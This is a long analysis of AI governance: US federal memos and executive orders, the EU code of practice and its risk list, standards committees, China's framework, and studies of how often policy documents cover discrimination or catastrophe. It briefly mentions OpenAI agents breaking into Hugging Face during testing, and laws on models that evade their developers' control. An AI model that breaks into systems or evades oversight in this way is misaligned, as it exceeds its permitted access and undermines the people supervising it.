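| Categories | Rights-impacting; safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Testing and impact assessment before use | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring and human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Human review or appeal | Yes, for rights-impacting uses | Yes, where appropriate |
| Separate duty to find and reduce discrimination | Yes, for rights-impacting uses | No, but the impact assessment covers civil rights |
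| Notice to a person who receives an adverse decision | Yes, for rights-impacting uses | No |
| Chance to opt out | Where practicable, for rights-impacting uses | No |
| Duty to stop uses that break the rules | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a federal agency rejects a job applicant because a CV-ranking tool misread her experience. Under both memos, M-24-10 and M-25-21, the agency should have tested the tool before using it. M-24-10 also required the agency to tell her that AI had played a part. Under M-25-21 she may be able to appeal, but she might not know that AI was involved.

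Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies* notes that agencies must still publish a list of their AI uses every year and give public reasons when they waive a safeguard. Agencies also keep their chief AI officers. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that at least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024, and describes the 2025 memos as largely continuing Biden's policy.

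The job of those officers has changed. MeriTalk quotes a White House fact sheet that calls them "change agents and AI advocates" rather than supervisors of bureaucracy. They can also waive the safeguards, so the person who decides whether a project may skip a test is now supposed to promote projects like it. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that the new memo gave agencies a fresh 365 days to document compliance with Trump's minimum practices, though they had been under Biden's for only four months.

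Friedler (2026) traces both memos to earlier work on civil rights by campaigners, academics and officials, which would help explain why so much survived. Friedler helped to announce the *Blueprint* and so has an interest in its influence, but the wording of Biden's order supports this account. Another possible explanation is that OMB had other legal grounds for the rules. Its memo under Trump cites two statutes on government use of AI and an order that Trump signed in 2020. It also gives a reason that Biden's officials could have given, which is that innovation should not come "at the expense of the American people".

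### The institute that lost the word "safety"

Biden's Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside NIST, the standards agency. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the terms, under which NIST would have access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for publishing the test results.

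In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would work with industry on voluntary standards and concentrate on demonstrable risks, with cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons as the main examples. Section 4 of Biden's order had already covered those dangers.

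The institute continued testing models after it was renamed CAISI. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI review their models before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), which adds that the administration had until recently played down safety concerns. They joined two companies that had signed such agreements under Biden, bringing the total to five.

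### Federal action against state laws

The administration has been much more hostile to state laws on discrimination. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order that called for a single national policy on AI. It argued that fifty sets of rules are costly, especially for start-ups, and that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models. It cited Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force AI to give false answers to avoid worse outcomes for protected groups. An earlier draft, leaked to the press, had also criticized California's SB 53 as based on speculation about catastrophe, but the signed order omitted that criticism.

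An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so Trump used other tools:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to sue states.
- The Commerce Department had to list burdensome state laws, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI alter truthful outputs.
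- White House advisers had to draft a proposal for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

The White House published its National Policy Framework for AI in March 2026, and bills on pre-emption are before Congress. The Justice Department backed xAI's suit against Colorado's act. Colorado replaced the act, but federal pressure was probably only one of the causes, because businesses had already been fighting it for two years.

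The complaint about cost is reasonable, since an employer that hires in several states has to follow several definitions of an automated decision. The complaint about truth is weaker, because Colorado's duty of care did not require equal results for every group, and removing a disparity can make a decision more accurate, as the health-care algorithm that overlooked Black patients shows.

Trump has also used government purchasing to fight ideological bias, ordering agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Biden had told agencies to consider bias when they bought AI, but he meant bias against groups of people. The two presidents used roughly the same instrument for different purposes, which weakens the idea that each framing produces its own instruments.

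### What frontier developers must do in 2026

Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May 2026 on testing frontier models, but cancelled the event. According to Fortune (2026), he said he didn't want to "get in the way of" America's lead over China. The draft would have invited companies to give the government access to new models 90 days before release. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies feared that they would face delays and might be unable to share models with allied countries for testing. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it.

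The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days, as Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) noted. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of this order, number 14409. It works in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models".
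2. A developer may ask whether its model counts, and may then give the government access for "up to 30 days" before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which could include operators of critical infrastructure that want to repair their systems first.

All of this is voluntary. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer three days. The order says that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It also says that American AI leads the world partly because the government refuses to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation", but accepts that advanced models create new national security problems.

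Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the scheme works. Officials met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to pass them, but the reason for keeping the terms for companies secret is less clear.

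On 29 September Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text suggests Congress might "over time" turn the steps into law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that a ten-person board will oversee the companies, and that agencies must now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

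None of these arrangements requires a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, but the government has other powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Companies may volunteer because they know this can happen.

### What lasted, and possible reasons

| Biden-era instrument | Main framing | Whom did it bind? | After January 2025 |
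|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs and clusters | Catastrophic | Companies | Ended |
| Testing agreements | Catastrophic | Only companies that agreed | Kept, with more companies |
| AI Safety Institute | Catastrophic | Nobody | Kept under a new name |
| Minimum practices for agencies' own AI | Sociotechnical | Federal agencies | Rewritten, with most safeguards kept |
| Advice on discrimination by employers and landlords | Sociotechnical | Nobody directly, but it explained binding law | Lost White House support |

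Some measures from each framing survived and others did not. Who bore the burden of a measure is a better predictor of its survival than its framing. Trump removed the one new compulsory duty on companies but kept rules for agencies and arrangements that companies join by choice. That fits the reasons he gives, since he objects to regulating industry but not to instructing his own officials.

The advice on discrimination fits less well, because it put no new duty on anybody, and here the named harm seems to matter. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage one group even if nobody intends it. This is the kind of harm an impact ratio measures. The administration regards such rules as unfair in themselves, and would presumably have dropped the advice even if it had cost companies nothing.

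National security probably helped protect the testing, but it did not protect all the catastrophic instruments. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. This shift narrowed the testing, because the classified tests under the June order cover only hacking, whereas Biden's definition also included weapons and loss of control. CAISI's agreements may fill part of this gap. Trump dropped the compute reports, even though they rested on a defence statute and so had the strongest link to national security of anything in Biden's order.

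Party politics explains how quickly Trump revoked Biden's order better than it explains what changed in substance. He revoked it on his first day, but didn't tell officials to review what agencies had done under it until three days later (Federal Register, 2025). Someone who objected to particular measures would normally review them before revoking the order. The review left much of the work in place, which suggests that Trump objected in large part to Biden's name on the order.

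Events also mattered. The administration showed little interest in testing models during 2025 but took it up in 2026, after it became worried about what they could do to computer networks. With only one change of government and five instruments to compare, nobody can separate these causes cleanly.

Whichever cause was decisive, the loss of the reports matters because officials would have learned from them about models still in training. Companies now volunteer access shortly before release, so the government may learn little about models that a company is still testing internally, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

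## Technical standards and codes of practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but doesn't define "adequate". The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the European Commission, is more specific. Developers who sign it must prepare for attackers including outsiders roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This definition is in the glossary of a web edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

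Legislatures can't rewrite a statute every time the technology changes, so they use words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "state of the art" and leave others to decide what companies have to do. The AI Act depends on this more than most laws do. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Act is a kind of product-safety law, and such laws rely heavily on standards bodies to write the operational rules. The American frontier laws that let developers follow a comparable federal rule also leave some of their content to others. People who win an argument about AI risk in parliament can therefore still lose it in a committee, where few voters would notice.

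### Two voluntary texts from NIST

NIST, the American standards agency, has written two non-binding texts, one close to each framing. Its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) calls AI systems socio-technical and lists harms to people, organisations and ecosystems.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft known as AI 800-1, covers the risk that people will use a general model to do harm. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), which commented on the draft, describes its subject as risks to public safety and national security. TrustThink (2025), which catalogues such documents, says the draft is mainly for the model's original developer.

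| Step | AI Risk Management Framework | Draft AI 800-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the risks | "Map": describe the system's purpose, its setting and the people it may affect | Work out who might misuse the model, and how |
| Test | "Measure": check qualities such as reliability, privacy and fairness | Evaluate whether the model would help them |
| Act | "Manage": rank the risks and treat them, or stop using the system | Release the model with suitable safeguards, then monitor misuse and respond |
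| Organise and inform | "Govern": assign responsibility and train staff, at every stage | Disclose information about misuse risks |

If an employer wants to rank job applicants with a general model, someone following the "map" step of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework would ask who the applicants are and what happens to those with low scores. Under AI 800-1, they would instead ask which attackers might want the model and what it would let those attackers do that they can't do already.

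NIST has not settled the future of either text. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST says it is revising the framework, and the 2023 text remains online. One passage clearly at risk is NIST's advice to prioritize workforce "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risks. The White House's instruction doesn't mention bias or discrimination, so NIST could keep fairness among the qualities of trustworthy AI, which AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* lists as also including safety, security and privacy.

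AI 800-1 has fared no better, although its subject is much closer to the administration's stated worries. NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025 and doesn't seem to have published a final version. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) described the project as still active, but only as of August 2025.

A voluntary text can gain legal force when a law refers to it. Colorado's repealed 2024 act offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with the latest version of NIST's framework, or with a comparable one. The White House could therefore have changed what counted as compliance in Colorado by instructing NIST to revise its framework, without a vote in Congress or the state legislature.

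NIST spent 18 months developing the framework with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. Werner reports that the AI Safety Institute wrote AI 800-1 and revised it after comments from more than 70 experts. The framework probably covers so many harms partly because each group could add one and few had a reason to remove any. The groups would have found it far harder to agree on how much harm is too much, and NIST leaves that decision to each organisation that uses the framework.

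### What the European code asks of developers

Europe's code is also voluntary, but the law behind it is binding. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with Article 55, and signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

| Duty in Article 55 | What a signatory promises |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | To try at least as hard as a likely attacker to bring out dangerous abilities, and to give independent evaluators free access in most cases |
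| Assess and reduce systemic risks | To set limits in advance, add a safety margin and proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| Report serious incidents | To keep records before anything goes wrong, and to report to the AI Office |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure | To name the attackers it must withstand, and to guard the weights until it publishes or deletes them |

Under the code, as under California's SB 53, each developer writes its own safety framework and decides which risks are acceptable, but the code gives developers less freedom. For weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, a developer must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. If the developer finds a risk unacceptable, it must withhold,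 restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

These duties are expensive and can at worst stop a product launch, so it matters a great deal which risks every signatory has to assess.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The AI Office chose independent experts to chair the drafting of the code of practice, and close to 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society took part. The European Commission published the first draft in November 2024. The draft listed six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The list did not include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse or AI-generated intimate images made without consent, but the chairs asked for advice on both.

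The digital-rights group CDT (2024) criticized the draft for listing discrimination last and defining it narrowly, despite plenty of research on bias in existing models. It also wanted privacy and sexual abuse images added to the list of risks. In comments titled *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face objected that developers would devote substantial resources to risks with little evidence. It said that risks with better evidence might then get too few resources, or be assessed with model tests that ignored how people use the model.

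The second draft, which the European Commission released in December 2024, kept discrimination as a risk and described it in more detail. One of its examples was a model that passes illegal discriminatory patterns on to the many applications that other companies build with it.

Discrimination then moved to an optional list in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

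| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Compulsory | Signatories may consider it |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, manipulation, discrimination | Compulsory | Signatories must consider it |
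| Third draft, March 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Optional | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must consider it, but assess it fully only if they find it systemic | As for discrimination |

The chairs based the change partly on the Act's definition of systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. They also thought other rules dealt better with risks to fundamental rights, and mentioned the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the GDPR and two EU laws on large online platforms.

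CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes both reasons. The Act's recitals name harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk and connect systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities. CDT also cites research in which larger language models were better at processing African American English but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

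The wording of the definition supports the chairs' position more than their critics acknowledged. A CV-ranking tool with 10 million parameters can discriminate, so discrimination is hardly specific to the most advanced models. Manipulation isn't specific to them either, since crude bots already spread propaganda. The chairs kept manipulation on the list by describing the form that worsens as models get better at persuasion, and they could have described discrimination in a similar way.

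Their argument about other laws is close to the sociotechnical framing, since it leaves discrimination to the people who build and use a hiring tool. That is often right, because only they know what the tool is for and who applies. CDT replies that the other laws leave gaps:

- A product can contain a very powerful model without being high-risk, and most of the Act's rights protections then don't apply.
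- The provider of a high-risk system has to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or information. It may be unable to change a bias inside somebody else's model, and the draft gave it little information about the training data.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many models belong to neither.

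CDT's objection has become stronger since then, because the chairs' answer depends partly on rules for high-risk hiring and credit systems that the EU has delayed until December 2027.

Other objections came from inside the process. In a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (5Rights Foundation, 2025), civil society participants asked the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, not to leave abuse images and fundamental rights to voluntary measures. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) described the process as "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". Two of them were members of the drafting groups, and Caroli had helped to write the AI Act as a parliamentary adviser. They report that one workshop participant spoke of the need to reduce demands on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

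That remark is weak evidence of why the chairs took discrimination off the compulsory list. Companies had their own workshops with the chairs, but the chairs also received 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs' own views are another possible explanation. Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical safeguards, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and one vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, had co-written the paper on tort law and frontier AI. But Bengio and his fellow chairs had put discrimination on the list in the first place, so their views alone can't explain why they removed it.

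The final code partly answered the critics. Developers must now draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy and abuse images when they look for systemic risks, but they can still set discrimination aside if they conclude it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, said developers had won important concessions and had no excuse not to uphold the code. He and several colleagues also complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency.

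The chairs kept their reading of the law. In a statement published with the final code, they urged the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, which would have been hard to reconcile with a broad definition of systemic risk.

The third draft would have required a company to report a serious infringement of EU law on fundamental rights within 15 days, even though the company had no duty to look for discrimination beforehand. The deadline for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure would have been two days.

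### Can engineers standardise rights?

The standards for high-risk systems, on which the chairs' argument partly depends, come from JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) describes them as a way for companies to comply with the Act's high-risk requirements. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A separate standard covers the company's quality management.

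Companies don't have to use the standards, but a company that follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and lists it if satisfied.

Most of the important standards are unfinished. A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in development. The drafts include standards on risk management and trustworthiness. The published documents include one on the skills that professional AI ethicists need.

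The quality management standard, EN 18286, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Adoption doesn't mean the Commission has accepted it, and a catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listed it in the summer as not harmonised with the Act.

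Smith, a specialist in AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the tight deadline and the standards organisations' limited resources. Smith adds that JTC 21 has to find consensus in one of the largest and most diverse committees in memory, and that it can't simply adopt an international standard because the Act contains requirements that no existing one covers.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that some drafts could skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would then address the enquiry comments in the next version. Companies could meanwhile use the first version with its faults, which is a disadvantage for rights groups that find a fault late. EN 18286 seems to have had a formal vote anyway, since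 CEN's catalogue lists the vote as closing on 11 June 2026.

The more basic dispute is whether a technical committee should define how to protect rights at all. A standard on bias could set a minimum impact ratio, such as 0.80, but the committee would then in effect be deciding how much inequality the Act tolerates. Or the standard could require a company only to measure the ratio, record it and explain its response. A tool with a ratio of 0.60 might then comply if the company documented it properly. Discrimination law would still apply in both cases, but a rejected applicant might have to argue against a company that had followed an official standard.

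The Act itself leans towards procedure. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divided its high-risk requirements into 87 duties, which four raters with backgrounds in AI then classified. Most duties required a management process or a document, and only a minority dealt directly with a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. This emphasis on procedure makes the committee's job easier, because engineers can standardise a process without deciding what is fair, but it also makes compliance a poorer guide to whether a system treats people well.

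Engineers can turn some rights into features that a tester can check. Europe's accessibility standard for digital products, EN 301 549, does this for a disabled person's right to use a service, for example by checking whether the service works without a mouse. Many people would agree on whether a service passes that test, but they disagree about how to weigh one group's rejections against another's. If the standards don't sufficiently address fundamental rights, the European Commission can write its own specifications, as CDT points out.

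Who sits on the committee therefore matters. National standards bodies nominate the experts, and employers usually pay for their time, which favours large companies over charities and trade unions. The complainant in a case before the European Ombudsman had questioned the Commission about the range of experts in JTC 21 and the transparency rules for its parent organisations. Outsiders have also found the work hard to follow, and they can't object to how a draft treats discrimination, for example, until they have seen it. On the AI Standards Hub, the maker of a public tracker of the standards says that getting a clear picture used to require access to committee meetings or scraps of minutes and draft work programmes.

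### China's list of both kinds of risk

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers both catastrophic and sociotechnical risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's long-standing focus on "information content". A summary on Longterm Wiki also lists assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and effects on jobs. The sociotechnical part differs from Europe's because the concern about information content includes protecting the state from what people might read, which is not a matter of users' rights.

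TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is not binding. It grades risks by level, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), a report in Chinese state media. It also gives technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It has no fines, no compulsory list of risks for developers to assess and no right of appeal.

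China's AI Safety Governance Framework may show where binding rules will go, because of who wrote it. The country's internet regulator works through a standards committee, TC260, and keeps its influence over AI policy by updating the framework every year, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Longterm Wiki lists Alibaba, Huawei and leading universities among the contributors. The regulator can therefore try out an idea with the companies it supervises before making it compulsory.

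TC260's more detailed standards have more immediate effects. One of them, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. The "GB/T" in its number means it is recommended, not compulsory. But Chinese regulators used an earlier version when they reviewed chatbots before public release, so companies that wanted approval effectively had to follow it.

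China's framework could list risks involving both weapons and jobs with little burden on anyone, because companies don't have to act on the risks it lists. In Europe, a risk on the compulsory list subjects companies to measurable limits and tests, and may force them to cancel a release, so companies had reason to want a short list and rights groups had reason to fight for a longer one.

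## What counts of documents and experiments on attention show

The dispute over Europe's code of practice concerned a single list of risks. Researchers have also counted which risks appear in about a thousand laws, bills and policy documents. Their counts show what officials write about, which is weak evidence of what they require.

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score more than 950 texts against a list of 24 risks. The texts came from AGORA, an archive of documents that deal directly with AI, kept by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. CSET ran the count with the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A 2026 update by the MIT AI Risk Repository brought the number of texts to more than 1,000.

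The team chose the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after a small test that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to find coverage of a risk wherever a text uses governance language. A systematic validation is still under way, so small differences in coverage between risks mean little.

### What 684 federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers the US federal documents in the archive from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. The model had given a document 1 for a risk it didn't mention, 2 for a brief mention without specific measures, and 3 for clear measures and procedures, typically at least a paragraph long. A bill with only a warning about biased software in its preamble would get a 2 for discrimination, and one with procedures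 for an agency to test for bias would get a 3.

| Risk | Documents that mention it, out of 684 | Mentions that come with concrete measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 (43%) |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 (26%) |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 (33%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 (43%) |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 (26%) |

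Federal texts mention discrimination and weapons about equally often, and 43% of the mentions of each come with measures, so there is no sign that drafters take one framing more seriously than the other. Misaligned goals, the most speculative part of the catastrophic framing, get much less attention. The share of their mentions that come with measures is also low, but that finding is less certain. If the language model wrongly scored just five of those 38 documents as 2, the true share would be 39%.

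Adding up the rows would not give a correct total for each framing, because one document may mention several risks and some categories fit both framings. For example, security flaws in AI systems, which 332 documents mention, could let someone steal patients' records or the weights of a dangerous model.

A high score also doesn't mean a rule exists. The 684 documents include bills that never passed, and a major executive order counts the same as a narrow clause about one agency. Hung and colleagues therefore say they mainly measure "documentary attention". The archive usually leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, federal employment discrimination law covers a CV-ranking tool, but neither that law nor the criminal law on biological weapons adds anything to the discrimination or weapons rows.

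The counts by sector partly reflect what the federal government can most easily control. Of the 684 documents, 415 mention national security and 392 mention the rest of public administration, compared with 170 for health care and 93 for finance. Yet in a survey of 272 experts, the median rating of finance was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks. Banks and hospitals have long had their own regulators and laws, so the low counts do not necessarily show neglect of lending and medical care, which are typical settings for sociotechnical harm.

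*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) analyses 147 AI provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them in annual defence acts. Most of the provisions commission studies, fund research and training, or bring people together to discuss AI, and very few place concrete requirements on AI systems.

The archive's labels can also be misleading here. Some provisions labeled "safety" are meant to keep military systems working without GPS, and one labeled "rights" requires a study of how people deceive soldiers and their families online. Congress has enacted little based on either framing, so there was little federal law that one could have gained at the other's expense.

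### What state committees wrote before their states legislated

The federal count leaves out the states, where most of the binding American laws on AI come from. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examines 18 reports by AI study committees set up by state legislatures and governors. It records which of the same 24 risks each report mentions and compares the results with the 65 research documents that the list of risks was drawn from.

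| Risk | State reports that mention it | Research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 59% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 0% | 48% |

Each of the 18 reports accounts for more than five percentage points. The 16% for weapons is presumably three reports, although the study's text gives 13%, which doesn't match any whole number of reports. The comparison is also uneven, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, because the research documents set out to catalogue risks, while a committee report may have been about something else, such as how the state could use AI.

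Still, the state committees worried much more about discrimination than about catastrophe. Companies played a large part in some of their discussions. New Jersey's committee drew on 35 outside participants, of whom 19 came from companies, 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

The reports were a poor guide to legislation. None mentioned misaligned goals, yet California and Illinois, both in the sample, later passed laws covering models that evade their developers' control. California's document in the sample is a 2023 report on generative AI. The sample of 18 doesn't include the 2025 report on frontier models, which influenced SB 53. Because a single well-placed report can matter more than a dozen others, counting reports doesn't measure their influence.

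An American archive is an even worse guide to Europe. A count like this would give the EU AI Act the same weight as a failed bill, although the Act binds companies in 27 countries. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an informal scoring exercise on a web forum, included European law. Only 2% of cases received its top score, for provisions backed by enforcement, and almost all of those were in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The exercise is rough, but it suggests that a mostly American count misses many of the rules that companies can be punished for breaking.

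### Do the two research communities talk to each other?

Many of the experts who advise legislators are researchers. If researchers who study biased software rarely meet those who study loss of control over AI, legislators may get two separate sets of proposals.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from before mid-July 2025 for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. About half came from the two main conferences on AI ethics, and the rest from AI safety researchers and laboratories. They used a language model to rate each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field's views and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Of the papers, 95.4% scored low on both and were classified as "disengagement".

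The 95.4% of papers counted as disengaged include some that cite the other field in passing without discussing its views. The share that never refers to the other field is 75% in ethics and 60% in safety. A paper can also be disengaged simply because its topic is unrelated to the other field's concerns. For example, a paper on helping self-driving cars see in fog has no obvious reason to discuss bias in hiring.

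Of the other 163 papers, 72 discuss both fields' concerns without connecting them much, 59 combine them, and 32 attack the other field's whole approach. Twenty-six of those 32 are ethics papers, some of which argue that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack.

The overall pattern is more reliable than these small groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 of the papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. They rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the two researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings. Only 100 of the 272 papers were from the disengaged group. If the model misclassified even 1% of that group, it missed about 34 papers, which is more than the number of attacks it found.

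Of the 163 papers, about three quarters from each field discuss what evaluations of AI systems can establish, a problem that affects bias audits as much as tests for dangerous capabilities. The fields differ more in their attention to legal instruments. Among the papers that combine the fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discuss public oversight, including auditing and incident reporting, compared with one of the 21 from ethics.

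Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked instead at who writes papers together. They filtered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences down to 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-author ties connect people in the same field. The share would be about 50% if the two groups were roughly equal in size and people chose their co-authors at random.

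Part of this result follows from the method. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label. By definition, an author with only safety papers can't have co-written one with an author who has only ethics papers, so every tie between the fields must involve an author who has written both kinds. These authors make up 51% of the network, which suggests that the two communities are not sealed off from each other.

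Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two fields. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this dependence has nothing to do with safety and ethics. Their measure of distance is better evidence of a real but modest divide. Chains of up to five ties connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

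### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Many critics of the catastrophic framing fear that it draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for action on actual risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

The argument works even if everyone who talks about extinction is sincere. Legislatures have limited hearing days, regulators have limited staff and foundations have limited budgets. A committee that spends its spring on a bill about frontier models may have no time left for one about tenant screening. Extinction is also so much worse than an unfair rejection that anyone comparing the two could always give the tenant or job applicant lower priority. Companies may welcome this, since a rule about future models can cost them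 less today than compensating people harmed by current ones.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out a more elaborate version of this argument and test its premises. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation.
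- It helps companies to steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

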